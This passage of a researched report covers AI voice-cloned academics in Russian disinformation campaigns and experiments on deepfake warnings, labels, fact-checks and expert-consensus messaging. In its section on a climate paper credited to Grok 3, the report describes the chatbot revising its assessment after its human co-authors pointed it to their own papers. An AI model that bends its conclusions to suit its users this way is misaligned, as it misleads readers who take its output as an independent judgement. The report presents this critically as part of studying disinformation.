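One video opened with the historian Ronald Hutton discussing folklore, then cut to a portrait of Volodymyr Zelensky while a clone of Hutton's voice called the Ukrainian president a vampire who feeds on his citizens' lives. The original recording discussed vampires but did not mention Ukraine. The University of Bristol, where Hutton works, analysed the video and confirmed that AI was used. Hutton told The Insider that the political statements "do not represent my views".

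A later victim was Alan Read, a professor of theatre at King's College London. According to Mosolova's February 2026 BBC report, *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, forgers added a synthetic voice to a video his university had posted. The voice attacked President Macron and compared the European Union to the *Titanic*. Read found out when an obscure account tagged him in the video. NewsGuard, which tracks online falsehoods, said the pattern suggested the same network was responsible.

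Like the fake Taylor-Robinson on the menopause, the cloned Hutton and Read speak outside their fields. *Stolen voices* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, suggests that the operation chose academics because the public regards professors as authoritative but generally can't recognise them, so a false voice is hard to notice. In ISD's sample of 135 items from the first three months of 2025, the operation cloned academics' voices about four times as often as those of people from other sectors.

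Most of the messages were about war and politics, where there may be no expert consensus to attack. ISD also mentions clips in which academics seemed to criticise vaccines, but does not say how many.

### The reach of the cloned voices

The videos seem to have reached few real people. In ISD's first sample, one post drew more than 4.2 million views and the rest got little attention from real users. Bots supplied most of the likes and shares, often within a single minute. The widely viewed post was a fake news report, with no cloned professor, claiming that the US aid agency had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. NewsGuard's *Russia’s Latest Target* puts its total at 31 million views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. The people who shared it probably mattered more than the news brand it imitated.

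The operators then largely stopped impersonating individuals. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) reports that posts impersonating journalists, academics and other individuals fell from about 37% of the total in one quarter to 7% in the next, while those impersonating media organisations rose from 50% to 70%. ISD thinks the operators wanted to produce material faster and more simply. Cloning professors may also have achieved too little for the effort, but ISD has no evidence on that. X removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and ISD found no notable engagement from real users with the rest.

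Newer videos may get more views. Mosolova writes that some in the same wave as Read's had hundreds of thousands, though she gives no figure for his. None of these investigators surveyed viewers about what they believed.

The fakes may be meant for journalists and fact-checkers as well as ordinary viewers. The operators send them the fakes directly, apparently to waste their time or get coverage. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts nearly 600 pieces of false content and more than 700 emails to the campaign's targets since September 2024. A fake of a professor can serve the operators' purpose, and harm the professor, even if it has no real viewers.

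*The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, describes another Russia-linked operation, which used real experts' names without cloning anyone. Its operators used ChatGPT to build a research institute complete with papers, and listed experts who had never agreed to take part, including some who worked at the Council. The operation's posts reached few people, but its tactic resembles that of the Leipzig Declaration, whose organiser listed scientists who denied signing it.

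### A climate paper by Grok 3

The clearest attack on a scientific consensus among these cases was an article that the journal *Science of Climate Change* published in March 2025. It blamed warming on natural causes and named Grok 3 beta, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author instead of using a scientist's stolen identity. In *Flooding the academic zone with shit?*, Acquier and Cossey (2025) call it an "academic deepfake", which they define as content made with AI to imitate academic work in order to confuse or deceive people.

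The two ESCP Business School researchers have good reasons to distrust the article:

- The journal accepted it 12 days after submission, and the acknowledgements thank one reviewer and the editor-in-chief.
- The journal exists partly to publish work that contradicts the UN climate panel.
- The human co-authors told Grok that it had left out papers by the editor-in-chief and by one of themselves, Willie Soon, and it revised its assessment.

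Grok was hardly an independent author, because it changed its assessment after its co-authors supplied their own papers. This undermines the article's main selling point, since its promoters presented Grok's authorship as a sign of objectivity.

"Deepfake" is still a misleading word for the article, because the co-authors openly named the chatbot and described how they had used it, and nobody is shown saying something they did not say. The article relies on the form of a scholarly paper and the supposed neutrality of a machine. It is more like the manuscript in the Oregon Petition's mailing, which imitated a journal's layout, than like the cloned Hutton. Social media posts nevertheless presented it as peer-reviewed research that had debunked the consensus.

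Acquier and Cossey are more worried that if such papers multiplied, people might misjudge how far scientists agree. If 97% of 1,000 genuine papers accepted human-caused warming and someone added 100 generated papers denying it, the share in a simple count would fall to 88%, although no scientist had changed their mind. Specialists would discount the new papers because of the journals they appeared in. Outsiders would find that harder, and when Acquier and Cossey wrote, *Science of Climate Change* was not on Beall's list, a well-known list of predatory journals.

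## Warnings, labels and corrections after a faked video

The fake videos of David Taylor-Robinson stayed on TikTok for more than six weeks after a colleague spotted them. In that time a platform or fact-checker could have warned viewers, labelled the clips as AI-generated or published a correction. All three responses depend on people disregarding a video once they learn that it is fake, but in experiments many people continue to rely on it.

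### Warnings about a particular video

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, by Emily Spearing and four colleagues, reports two experiments that tested warnings, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, which included a statement by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. In each experiment, about 1,000 participants then watched a deepfake, just under a minute long, in which a woman said on a podcast that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. Half of them first read a notice that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The remaining 250 or so saw no video. Everyone rated Whittaker's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to 3 (definitely yes).

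In the first experiment, the warning lowered guilt ratings by about three quarters of a standard deviation, judging by the published test statistics. Warned viewers still thought Whittaker guiltier than people who had seen no video did. Viewers also believed the woman more when the team gave her an Indian accent rather than a British one. The team had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found a bias against foreign accents. One tentative explanation is that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, British viewers might be less suspicious of a cloned foreign scientist than of a cloned British one.

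The second experiment varied the woman's reputation. A voiceover introduced her either as "Dr Anjali Patel", a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers found the GP's information more reliable, but they were just as likely to think that her video was a deepfake (p = 0.79). They seem to have judged separately whether the clip was genuine and whether the speaker was trustworthy. The GP's accusation also had more effect than the fraudster's on viewers who had been warned. Based on the published statistics, it raised guilt ratings by about 0.45 standard deviations more among warned viewers, compared with about 0.9 more among unwarned ones.

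The warning worked better against the GP's video, probably because her video had influenced viewers more to begin with. It lowered guilt ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations when she was the speaker and by 0.3 when the fraudster was. It also reduced the perceived reliability of her video more. Spearing's team finds this encouraging, since forgers are likely to impersonate trusted people. But the test statistics imply that the warning alone removed about a third of the effect that the GP's video had on unwarned viewers, and that the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half.

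Discrediting the speaker does not defend a real scientist who never made the statement, and Spearing's team does not recommend it. As a side effect, the warning made viewers find the voiceover less reliable, especially when it praised the woman rather than attacked her. A warning on a fake video of a real professor might likewise make people doubt true statements about her career. The experiments may overstate how well warnings work, because participants saw the notice by itself for at least five seconds, while a label on a social media post is easy to miss.

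### People who know that the video is fake

Some of Spearing's participants may not have believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, looked separately at people who did. Their three preregistered experiments, with 673 people in total, used deepfakes of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Between 45% and 54% of the people who were warned and afterwards agreed that the video was fake still judged the person in it guilty and gave its content as a reason. The figure was 10% to 12% in the control groups, who watched the official with slot-machine noise drowning out his confession.

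The second experiment also included a genuine video of an actor speaking the same script. The table gives average ratings of the official's guilt on the same −3 to 3 scale.

| Warning before the video | Genuine video | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, so the deepfake raised ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 after a specific warning. About 37% of its effect remained after the specific warning, but that percentage is rough because each group had only about 40 people.

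Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information after a clear and credible correction. One theory is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. Without the woman's accusation, nobody knows who drove the car, and people may prefer a discredited answer to no answer.

The use of fictional people may exaggerate the problem. Participants may have called the official guilty in the way that filmgoers call a villain guilty, knowing that the story is invented. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this could partly explain their results. Spearing's experiments have the same weakness.

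### Labels for AI-generated content

Platforms often use a weaker notice than Spearing's warning, labelling content as AI-generated but not as false. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some of them labelled. Every label reduced belief in the post's claims, but the size of the reduction depended on the wording. In the first of two experiments, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. The plain AI label made almost no difference to whether people said they would share the post.

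Labels seem to do even less for written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read a policy message that moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, 92% believed it, but neither label significantly changed the message's effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect.

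Viewers who find an argument persuasive in a video labeled as fake aren't necessarily making a mistake, because an argument is as good or bad whoever makes it. But someone who believes a claim only because a climatologist made it has no reason left to believe it after learning that she didn't. A faked clip of her can include both a verdict on human emissions and a misleading argument about past temperatures. A label that viewers accept should remove their reason to believe the verdict, but it doesn't rebut the argument, which needs a separate correction.

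Two recent studies of AI-generated videos, *From AI labels to trust* and *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, found that viewers thought labelled videos were less authentic, but that the label did not directly change viewers' trust.

Labels can also mislead people about posts that don't carry them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether news posts were true. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. But people in the groups that saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem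 to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a weak sign that the claim was true.

Platforms fail to label much AI-generated content. In October 2025, Indicator reported posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them. A reporter repeated the test with more than 200 items for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, which the news technology body IPTC dates to March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 out of 105. The reporter used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. A forger can use other tools, or take a screenshot of an image to remove the hidden data that platforms look for. Viewers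 who are used to looking for labels might then be more likely to trust an unlabelled fake professor.

### Fact-checks and debunking videos

A fact-check can explain what is false and why, which a label can't. Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos linked an innocent politician to a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Both AI-generated and conventionally edited videos damaged people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards the politician. Text-only fakes did not cause substantial damage. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it. However, in the Irish experiment that PsyPost describes, deepfakes did not consistently harm politicians more than the same stories in writing, so it is less certain that video does more damage than text.

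Fact-checks were less effective in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), co-written by Michael Hameleers, who also co-wrote the study of cold water and cancer. He and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people three times over a week in 2021, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Some watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol, or one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacked immigrants. Others watched a genuine speech.

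Viewers found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. Views on the issues did not change, and Americans did not become more sympathetic to the riot. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people even less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though the damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

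The wording of the corrections may partly explain the difference from Dan's result. According to Petrova, Hameleers's fact-checks refuted the statements in the videos point by point. A reader can learn that a statement is false and still blame the person who seemed to make it. The explanation is partial at best, because the same fact-checks made people doubt the footage.

Seeing a fake again may make it harder to correct, though the evidence conflicts. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* describes a study of 8,070 people in eight countries. Those who had already seen a viral deepfake of Kim Kardashian on social media were more likely than first-time viewers to believe its claim. But people who come across such videos may already be more inclined to believe them. In the US–Dutch experiment, where the researchers controlled how often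 people watched, a second viewing further damaged Pelosi's reputation without making the video more believable.

Corrections can also be videos. In *AI Can Correct but Not Convince*, 996 people watched a TikTok-style video containing health misinformation, and all but a control group then watched one of 16 debunking videos. Debunking reduced belief in the misinformation by about 25%, and human and AI-generated presenters did equally well. People trusted the human presenters more and were more willing to share their videos. Whether the presenter was a scientist or an influencer made no difference, which fits Heiss, Bode and colleagues' finding that a psychologist corrected a myth no better than an ordinary user. A hospital could use AI presenters to answer fakes of its doctors quickly, but viewers would then have to decide which of two AI-generated videos to believe.

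### When the victim is a scientist

None of the experiments on warnings and fact-checks above faked a real scientist, but the damage to the victim's reputation probably carries over to scientists. Weikmann and colleagues' experiment is further evidence of such damage, because viewers rated the deepfake as not very credible and still thought worse of the politician it showed. If the pattern among Pelosi's supporters holds, a climatologist impersonated in a deepfake would lose the most standing with people who already trusted her, who are also the most likely to rely on what she really says.

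Viewers' resistance to the fakes is less likely to carry over to fakes of scientists. People could tell something was wrong with the Pelosi video because they knew what she thought of the riot, but few people know what a particular climatologist thinks. Spearing's team suggests that warnings may work better when a fake contradicts a well-known person's earlier statements, and proposes testing warnings that point out the contradiction. Such warnings would give viewers the knowledge of the speaker that seemed to help people in Doss's experiment.

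A faked video of a scientist may change viewers' wider beliefs, even though the faked videos of politicians did not. People can decide whether the riot was justified without Pelosi's testimony, because that is largely a question of values. But a climatologist's statement about warming is evidence about the world, and many people have little else to go on.

Retracting an accusation leaves a crime unsolved, but a correction of a faked video of a climatologist can immediately give the accepted explanation of why the planet is warming. If false information persists because nothing replaces it, corrections should work better for established science than for Whittaker's hit-and-run. They would help less with a new disease or drug, where the true answer may still be unknown.

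### Training people to spot fakes

Nobody can issue a specific warning about a fake that has not been detected, so some researchers try to make viewers better detectors. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans:

- written tips on common errors in fake images
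- the same tips with examples
- a game about finding the errors
- practice with feedback but no tips
- an explanation of how AI generates images

Participants then judged whether 15 images were real. The lessons made them up to 13 percentage points better at recognising fakes, without making them more suspicious of real images. The second result is an advance on some earlier lessons, which had made people worse at recognising real images.

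Geissler's team tested still images and gave tips on spotting visible flaws such as inconsistent lighting and impossible anatomy. A forger who animates a real photograph of a professor starts with correct lighting and anatomy, so the video may have fewer of these flaws.

Even a 13-point gain would leave viewers with weak evidence. Suppose a lesson raised the share of fake speakers that people caught in Shykula's study by 13 percentage points, without making them doubt more of the genuine clips. The likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict would rise from 2.2 to 2.7. For a clip that was equally likely to be real or fake, that verdict would mean a 73% chance that it was fake, up from 69% before the lesson.

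General tips on questioning news sources did worse, with almost no measurable effect in Hameleers's experiment. The two trials of inoculation against deepfakes had better results, but a video can still influence people who know it is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the warned participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

### The liar's dividend

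Forgeries also reduce the value of genuine recordings. *Real Fakes* (2022), by the philosopher Keith Harris, explains Don Fallis's comparison of deepfakes to harmless king snakes with the colouring of venomous coral snakes. As king snakes become more common, the colouring becomes a weaker sign that a snake is dangerous. Similarly, as forgeries become more common, a video becomes weaker evidence of what happened.

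Goldman's likelihood ratio can show how quickly the value falls. As an illustration, suppose that a genuine expert asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose also that a fraction f of clips are forgeries, which always assert the claim. The likelihood ratio of a clip is then

((1 − f) × 0.9 + f) ÷ ((1 − f) × 0.1 + f)

The first half is the probability that a clip asserts the claim if the claim is true, whether the clip is a genuine recording of the expert or a forgery. The second half is the same probability if the claim is false.

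| Share of clips that are forgeries (f) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 5% | 6.2 | 86% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The first few forgeries do the most damage per clip. If viewers think 5% of clips are forged, the likelihood ratio of a clip, which measures how strongly it supports a claim, falls by about a third. Agreement among experts also becomes weaker evidence. If viewers think half of all clips are forged, three experts who agree on video give a combined ratio of about 5, even if viewers treat the clips as independent. One fully trusted clip would give a ratio of 9.

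A recording's power to persuade depends on the share of recordings that viewers believe are forged, which may be far from the true share. A dishonest speaker caught on a genuine recording can benefit by raising that belief, which is called the liar's dividend. For example, if a leaked video shows a supplement company's chief scientist admitting that a product doesn't work, the company might say the video is AI-generated. It doesn't need to convince everyone, because the video loses most of its force once viewers believe that half of such recordings are forged. Harris adds that fakes make lying less risky in the first place, since liars have less to fear from video evidence.

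In the formula, a specific warning sets f to 100% for one clip, if people accept it, and should leave f unchanged for the others. A general warning raises f for every clip, including genuine ones.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general warning cut the average guilt rating after a genuine video confession from 2.18 to 1.49 (p = 0.011), with 39 people in each group. It also reduced a deepfake's influence about as much as a specific warning did. But it did not make people more likely to say that the genuine video was fake, so they may have become warier of the content without changing their minds about whether the footage was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether. Spearing's team reviewed earlier experiments and found that such warnings offer little or no help in detecting deepfakes and often lower trust in all content.

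*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports several studies in which politicians could win support by falsely claiming that real scandals about them were fake. The claim was less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning had a similar effect when attached to the genuine confession. It lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, though 66% of those viewers still judged the official guilty because of the video. In their third experiment, a false warning on the influencer's genuine confession had no significant effect.

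Some viewers dismiss recordings without any encouragement. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis of reactions to suspect footage from Sudan, found that people often resisted deepfakes because they disagreed politically, and showed little sign of being able to detect AI. Both results suggest that a viewer who dislikes climate policy would be quick to call a genuine video of a climatologist fake.

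In the closest test, *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) showed people an authentic political video about the European Union's Green Deal climate policy, followed in some groups by a false fact-check calling the video either misinformation or a deepfake. Both accusations made the video seem less credible, and the effect lasted three days. But people found the deepfake accusation less credible than the misinformation accusation, and neither changed their support for the policies in the video.

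Those participants could judge the policies for themselves, whereas viewers of a scientist's recording may depend on her word. Viewers could also extend that doubt to a scientist's own denial. If she posts a genuine video saying that an earlier one was fake, viewers have two clips in which she appears to contradict herself, and a forger can claim that the genuine one is the deepfake.

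## Telling people what most experts think: the Czech vaccination trial

A scientist who denounces a faked video of herself has only her word to set against the clip, but a medical association can answer with the views of thousands of its members. In 2021 a team of economists tested whether telling people doctors' views affects vaccination in the Czech Republic. They told a random half of 2,101 adults how many Czech doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, then recorded for nine months who got vaccinated (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022, *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*). Nobody in the trial saw a fake, but it is still useful evidence on defences against fakes because it measured behaviour, while most experiments on warnings and inoculation against misinformation measured opinions a few minutes later.

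### What doctors thought and what the public guessed

In February 2021 the team surveyed doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join. The Chamber contacted the 70% of members it reaches electronically, and 9,650 of them (24%) replied. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 2% did not, and 9% did not know. Nine in ten had received a dose or planned to, and 95% would recommend vaccination to their patients.

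The survey's response rate was 24%, so it could have overstated support for the vaccines if doctors who supported them were more likely to answer. But respondents resembled Czech doctors overall in age, gender, seniority and location, and 88% of the country's doctors later got vaccinated, although vaccination wasn't mandatory for any profession.

The public's average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines. The most common guess was 50%, and 88% of people guessed too low. About three quarters of the guesses (76%) fell between 20% and 80%, which suggests that most people thought doctors disagreed with one another. An attack on expert consensus is meant to create this belief. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists caused much of the error by giving sceptical and supportive experts equal time, but they could not test this.

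### Nine months of follow-up

On 15 March 2021, after recording everyone's guesses, the researchers showed 1,050 randomly chosen participants the results of the doctors' survey in three charts with short captions. The other 1,051 saw nothing about doctors. Most people could not yet get a vaccine at the time. The team questioned both groups another 11 times up to the end of November. Between 76% and 92% of participants answered each time, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other.

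| When | What the researchers measured | Difference between people who saw the charts and people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | Estimated share of doctors who trust the vaccines | +5 points |
| Two weeks later | Estimated share of doctors who want to be vaccinated | +6 points |
| Two weeks later | People who intend to get vaccinated | About +3 points |
| July to November | People with at least one dose | +3.5 to +4.4 points |
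| September and November | People who intend to get a booster | About +4 points |

The charts led to roughly one more vaccinated person for every 25 people who saw them. Between 70% and 75% of the control group had at least one dose in the months from July, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13% to 16%. The gap between the groups grew gradually as more age groups became eligible, then stayed about the same size, even through a severe wave of infections in November, so the charts did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

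The two figures for the effect on vaccination come from different statistical adjustments. By chance, the people who saw the charts were slightly less likely to be vaccinated already and expected slightly less support for the vaccines among doctors. The preregistered analysis did not adjust for those differences and gave 3.5 points (p = 0.026). Another analysis used an algorithm to choose which characteristics to adjust for from a longer list, and gave 4.4 points (p = 0.005). These p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 to 6.6 points and about 1.3 to 7.5 points, respectively. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than four points.

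### Checking the claims of vaccination

Participants reported their own vaccinations, and people who had just read that doctors approve of vaccines might feel some pressure to say yes. The researchers checked for this by having a different survey company ask the same panel the same question two weeks after the last round, in a differently designed questionnaire. Of the 1,672 people who answered both surveys, only two reported a vaccination in the first and denied it in the second, one from each group.

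The team also asked the 1,414 people who reported a dose to look at their official EU certificate and copy out details they would be unlikely to know otherwise, such as "SARS-CoV-2 mRNA" for the Pfizer vaccine. About 96% said they had the certificate with them, and independent raters judged that over 94% of those had looked at it. Both rates were similar in the two groups, so lying is unlikely to explain the gap.

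The change in behaviour was oddly large for such a small change in belief. The gateway belief model predicts that an effect shrinks at each step, but a rise of five or six percentage points in perceived consensus came with a rise of about four points in vaccination. Perhaps people's estimates rose much more on the day they saw the charts, and some made up their minds before the memory faded. The charts also showed what doctors would do for themselves and their patients, which may persuade people more than the percentage who "trust" a vaccine. Vaccination rose mainly among people who had underestimated doctors' support, as expected if correcting their estimates caused the increase, though Bartoš and colleagues call this analysis tentative. The control group was not shown a different message about vaccines, so part of the effect could come from a well-timed reminder.

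### Vaccine messages that changed no minds

Other trials of vaccine messages have been less successful. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, first surveyed 699 Polish adults and found that people who thought more scientists considered the vaccines safe were much more likely to think them effective (a correlation of 0.69). In two experiments, they then told people about the scientific consensus. Participants' estimates of agreement among scientists rose, and in one experiment the rise lasted at least a week, but their attitudes and intentions did not change significantly. Critics of the gateway model would expect this pattern.

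Timing may explain the difference from the Czech result. The Polish experiments took place in December 2021 and June 2022, when vaccines had long been free and more than 40% of Poles were still unvaccinated. Those people had presumably made up their minds, whereas in March 2021 most Czechs had not yet had the choice. The Polish experiments were also small, with about 1,660 people in total. Detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is typical for such messages, takes about 1,090 people in each group.

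*When experts matter* reports experiments with 5,087 people in Spain, in which no version of a consensus message changed beliefs about vaccines. A small sample is a less plausible explanation for this result. Messages about genetically modified food did raise both perceived consensus and the belief that it is safe, possibly because misperceptions about it were especially common in the sample. The Czech trial is therefore the best evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour, but it is a single trial, and it came at an unusually favourable moment.

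### Climate change and genetically modified food

Telling people that scientists agree reliably raises their estimate of that agreement but changes their own beliefs only a little. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The effect on belief means that the average person who read the message believed the facts more firmly than about 55% of those who did not. Results were similar for climate change and modified food, but there were too few vaccination experiments to draw a conclusion.

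Most of that research came from the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tried the same kind of message on 10,527 people on six continents. Participants underestimated the 97% consensus by an average of 12 percentage points, and the gap ranged from about 8 in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese one. Reading the true figure raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It also raised belief that climate change is happening (0.06), belief that humans cause it (0.10) and worry (0.05), but had no clear effect on support for public action (0.02).

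The message changed estimates more among people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, apparently because their initial estimates were less accurate. That is encouraging, because many expected these people to reject it. But *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 63 countries in which consensus messages worked only among liberals. The samples in the 27 countries were also not representative. About 68% of participants had a degree, and the Lebanese sample was nine people.

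A second version of the message added that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but it worked no better. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade people, because earlier research found that even a little perceived dissent can weaken such messages. People also already estimated this figure fairly accurately, so there was little to correct.

*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses data from the 27 countries and from 6,301 Americans and argues that the messages correct misperceptions, rather than just prompting participants to repeat a number they have read. The Czech result is better evidence against mere repetition, because remembering a number would not by itself lead people to get vaccinated.

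### A tournament of climate messages

Researchers led by Jan Voelkel, now at Cornell University, tested the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change on about 13,000 Americans in a megastudy, a single large experiment that compares many messages at once. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that several messages influenced the attitudes of both Democrats and Republicans. Messages about scientific consensus did the most to raise belief that the world has warmed over the past century, but only by a few percentage points. None of the ten made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organisations. Voelkel compares the messages to a physical therapy session, which shows what would have to change but does not fix the problem.

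The most successful message also warned readers about fake debates over the consensus, according to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*. That fits the results of the Oregon Petition experiments, but because the message again combined the consensus with a warning, we can't tell how much the warning contributed.

A consensus message may have affected vaccination but not donations because the two are different kinds of decision. People who hesitate over a vaccine often want to know whether it is safe, and doctors' agreement answers that question. People who already accept that the climate is warming may still have no spare money or doubt that a donation would help. If so, a fake that misleads people about expert agreement would also do the most harm where the experts' answer leads directly to a personal choice, as it often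 does in medicine.

### What agreement tells people about scientists

A high level of agreement can mean that scientists are good at finding the truth, or that they are all biased in the same way. Orchinik and colleagues studied which explanation people infer. They asked a representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides.

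Among the 847 participants who received no other information, each additional point of consensus raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. In the team's model, about 45% of the effect on belief passed through these judgments of scientists, with perceived skill mattering most. The share was 40% and 9% in two further experiments, so the size of this indirect effect is uncertain.

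Individual responses varied widely around the averages. When the imagined consensus rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54% of participants, perhaps because near-unanimity looked suspicious to them. Some of this must be noise, because 42% also lowered their rating when consensus rose from 50% to 75%, where suspicion makes less sense. Still, judgments about scientists' skill and bias were better predictors of who would react badly than party, age or education. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points, apparently by making the scientists seem more skilled.

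A viewer who believes the faked New Zealand eye specialist's story of a medical cartel could become more suspicious after hearing that 97% of doctors agree.

### Why a majority should be harder to fake than one voice

No experiment has directly tested the argument in this part. A forger can impersonate one doctor with some footage and a cloned voice, but to change the result of the Czech survey by answering it, the forger would have to pose as a doctor many times over. Lowering the share who trusted the vaccines from 89% to 80% would have taken about 1,090 additional sceptical responses, and the Chamber contacted only its own members.

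A survey also prepares people for dissent. About 190 of the 9,650 doctors said they did not trust the vaccines. Someone who knows this expects such doctors to exist, and so learns little from a clip of one, genuine or forged. The defence can also be used before the science is old and settled. The Czech team had its survey results within weeks, for a vaccine that was only a few months old.

This approach is vulnerable to forgery because the public sees only a chart with a logo on it, not the 9,650 doctors, and anyone can make another chart. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which people who read that only 63% of climate scientists agreed lowered their estimates from 79% to 67%, about as much as the true figure raised other people's. A false survey could therefore be as persuasive as a real one, and it would be cheaper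 to produce than an AI clone of a professor. A forger could also use a deepfake of a medical association's president to announce the invented result.

Many cloned scientists could achieve something similar without any numbers. If fifty familiar-looking doctors say on video that their colleagues privately disagree, a viewer may trust them over a percentage half remembered from a chart. The clones could also claim that their association pressed them to answer as they did, which would make the survey itself look biased. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* makes the general point in its title. A genuine survey has an advantage because its organisers can publish the method and thousands of real doctors remember whether they took part, but a viewer would have to look for this evidence.

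### The nearest test

Researchers do not seem to have tested a consensus message against a deepfaked dissenter. The closest experiment used a debate with a science denier. Kause and Schmid (2025), in *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, invented a disease called dysomeria and a vaccine against it, so that participants would have no prior opinion of either. They randomly assigned 1,020 people in Germany to learn beforehand that experts agreed the vaccine worked, to read a science advocate's rebuttal of the denier, to do both, or to do neither.

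Neither the consensus message nor the rebuttal made the denier's claims significantly less convincing or raised intentions to get vaccinated, and the combination did no better. The expected pattern did appear among people who correctly answered a question checking whether they had taken in the message. But Kause and Schmid had not planned that analysis, and the groups it compares are no longer random, since attentive people may differ in other ways.

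The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed the modest protection that van Stekelenburg's average suggests. The 97% message worked better against the contrarian scientists in Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker's false-balance experiment. A consensus message may also work less well for an invented disease, because participants had never heard of dysomeria and had no reason to care what experts on it thought.

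## Getting a fake removed and proving what a scientist said

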